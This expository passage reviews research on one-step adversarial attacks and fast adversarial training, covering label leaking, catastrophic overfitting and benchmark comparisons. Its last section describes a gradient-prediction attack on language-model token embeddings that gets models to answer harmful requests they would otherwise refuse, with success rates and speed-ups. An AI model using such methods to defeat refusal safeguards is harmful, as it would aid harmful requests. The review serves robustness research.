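Adversarial training is still a major use of one-step attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* trained Inception v3 by replacing half of the images in each batch with one-step adversarial images aimed at the least likely class. The researchers drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for each image, because networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value.

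The training made the network resistant to images produced by one step, but not to the rest of the ball. At an ε of 16, it raised accuracy on one-step images from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point. Against the iterated least-likely-class attack, it raised accuracy only from 0.7% to 1.5% at an ε of 16, and from 23.3% to 29.1% at an ε of 2. Against the untargeted iterated attack, the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

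This kind of learning can be narrow. In label leaking, for example, a network learns to identify the true label from the perturbation. A network trained on untargeted FGSM images correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images but 88.7% of FGSM images with an ε of 8. The researchers count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies one made without it.

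Label leaking didn't appear in a network trained and tested on least-likely-class images. That network's accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered images and 73.4% on adversarial ones. Leaking also disappears with iterated attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied. The researchers found that the MNIST network Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images leaked too, though on at most 79 of 10,000 test images, and nobody had noticed because the attack caused so many other errors.

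Avoiding the true label isn't enough to make a training method work. In another comparison, the researchers tested several networks on FGSM images with an ε of 8. Networks trained with steps towards a random class or the least likely class reached 76.5% and 76.2% accuracy, respectively. Training with steps away from the network's own predicted class gave 40.9%, only slightly better than the 37.9% for a network without adversarial training.

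### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

Later work on one-step training has mostly started from the untargeted rule. The main problem with one-step training is catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes how accuracy against multi-step attacks can drop to 0% within a few passes through the training data while accuracy against FGSM rises rapidly. Someone who tested the network only with FGSM would think the training was going well.

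*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares this collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern in its input. On this account, the network overfits to the perturbation, much as it does when labels leak. The cause is still under study. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to weight drift.

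There are now many ways to prevent the collapse, such as adding random noise before the step or penalising changes in the gradient. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast training methods using the same networks and training settings. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, where AutoAttack is the standard set of strong attacks:

| Training method | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
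|---|---|---|---|
| Plain one-step FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| One step after large random noise (N-FGSM) | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| One step, with label information removed (LIET) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| One step, with a penalty on inconsistent outputs (NuAT) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| Multi-step | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| Multi-step, with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

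Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training, but whether they surpass it depends on which multi-step row we use. They say they averaged the weights over the course of training for every method, so the last row seems the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the best one-step method is 0.4 percentage points behind and takes less than half the time.

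One-step training can also be less reliable. A method called ELLE averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, so at least one run must have failed badly. The benchmark keeps the best version of the network from each run, which can hide a collapse late in training.

Other recent results support this. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, the best one-step method reached 48.6% accuracy under AutoAttack after 1.2 hours of training. Standard ten-step training reached 48.3% in 2.3 hours, and TRADES, a stronger ten-step method, reached 50.2% in 3.5 hours. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports 59.3% for a new one-step method, which used about a tenth of the compute of the multi-step methods it beat. That figure was measured against a 50-step gradient attack, which is usually weaker than AutoAttack,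 so it isn't comparable with the others.

### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

Even one backward pass per example can be too slow when an attacker or tester needs a great many examples. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the backward pass by running the network only up to an intermediate layer and using a linear formula to predict the input gradient from that layer's activations. The attack then takes the sign of the predicted gradient and moves by ε as usual.

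They fit the formula beforehand on examples whose true gradients they have computed. They scale the gradient for each token, or piece of text, to a standard length because its direction matters more to the attack than its size. Their theory shows that a linear formula gives the best possible prediction in an idealised, infinitely wide network, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy in a real one.

The experiments used language models instead of image classifiers. The attack changed the lists of numbers that represent the tokens of a prompt, using the gradient of the target's logit alone. It counted as a success if the model gave a harmful answer to a request that it would otherwise have refused:

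| Model | Success, true gradient | Success, predicted gradient | Successes per second, true gradient | Successes per second, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | about 1.5 | 8.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 1.37 | 7.28 |

On Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell by almost half, but the attack made about 12 times as many attempts in the same time, so successes per second rose by 532%. The timing covers only producing the perturbation. The attacker still has to run the whole model to see whether the perturbation worked, so the overall saving would be smaller.

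The formula also takes time to fit. For an L2 version of the attack on Qwen2.5-3B, fitting took 159 to 260 seconds, and the faster attack would need about 1,300 to 2,100 examples to save that much time. Ciosek and colleagues warn that a new model or a different kind of prompt may require a new fit. On a second set of harmful requests, the sign step's success rate on Qwen2.5-3B was 22% with the true gradient and 4% with the predicted one.

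Iteration also helps much less with predicted gradients. On Qwen3-4B, taking ten steps instead of one raised the success rate from 12.6% to 35.6% with true gradients, but lowered it from 6.8% to 3.9% with predicted ones. Ciosek and colleagues think the prediction errors compound from step to step.
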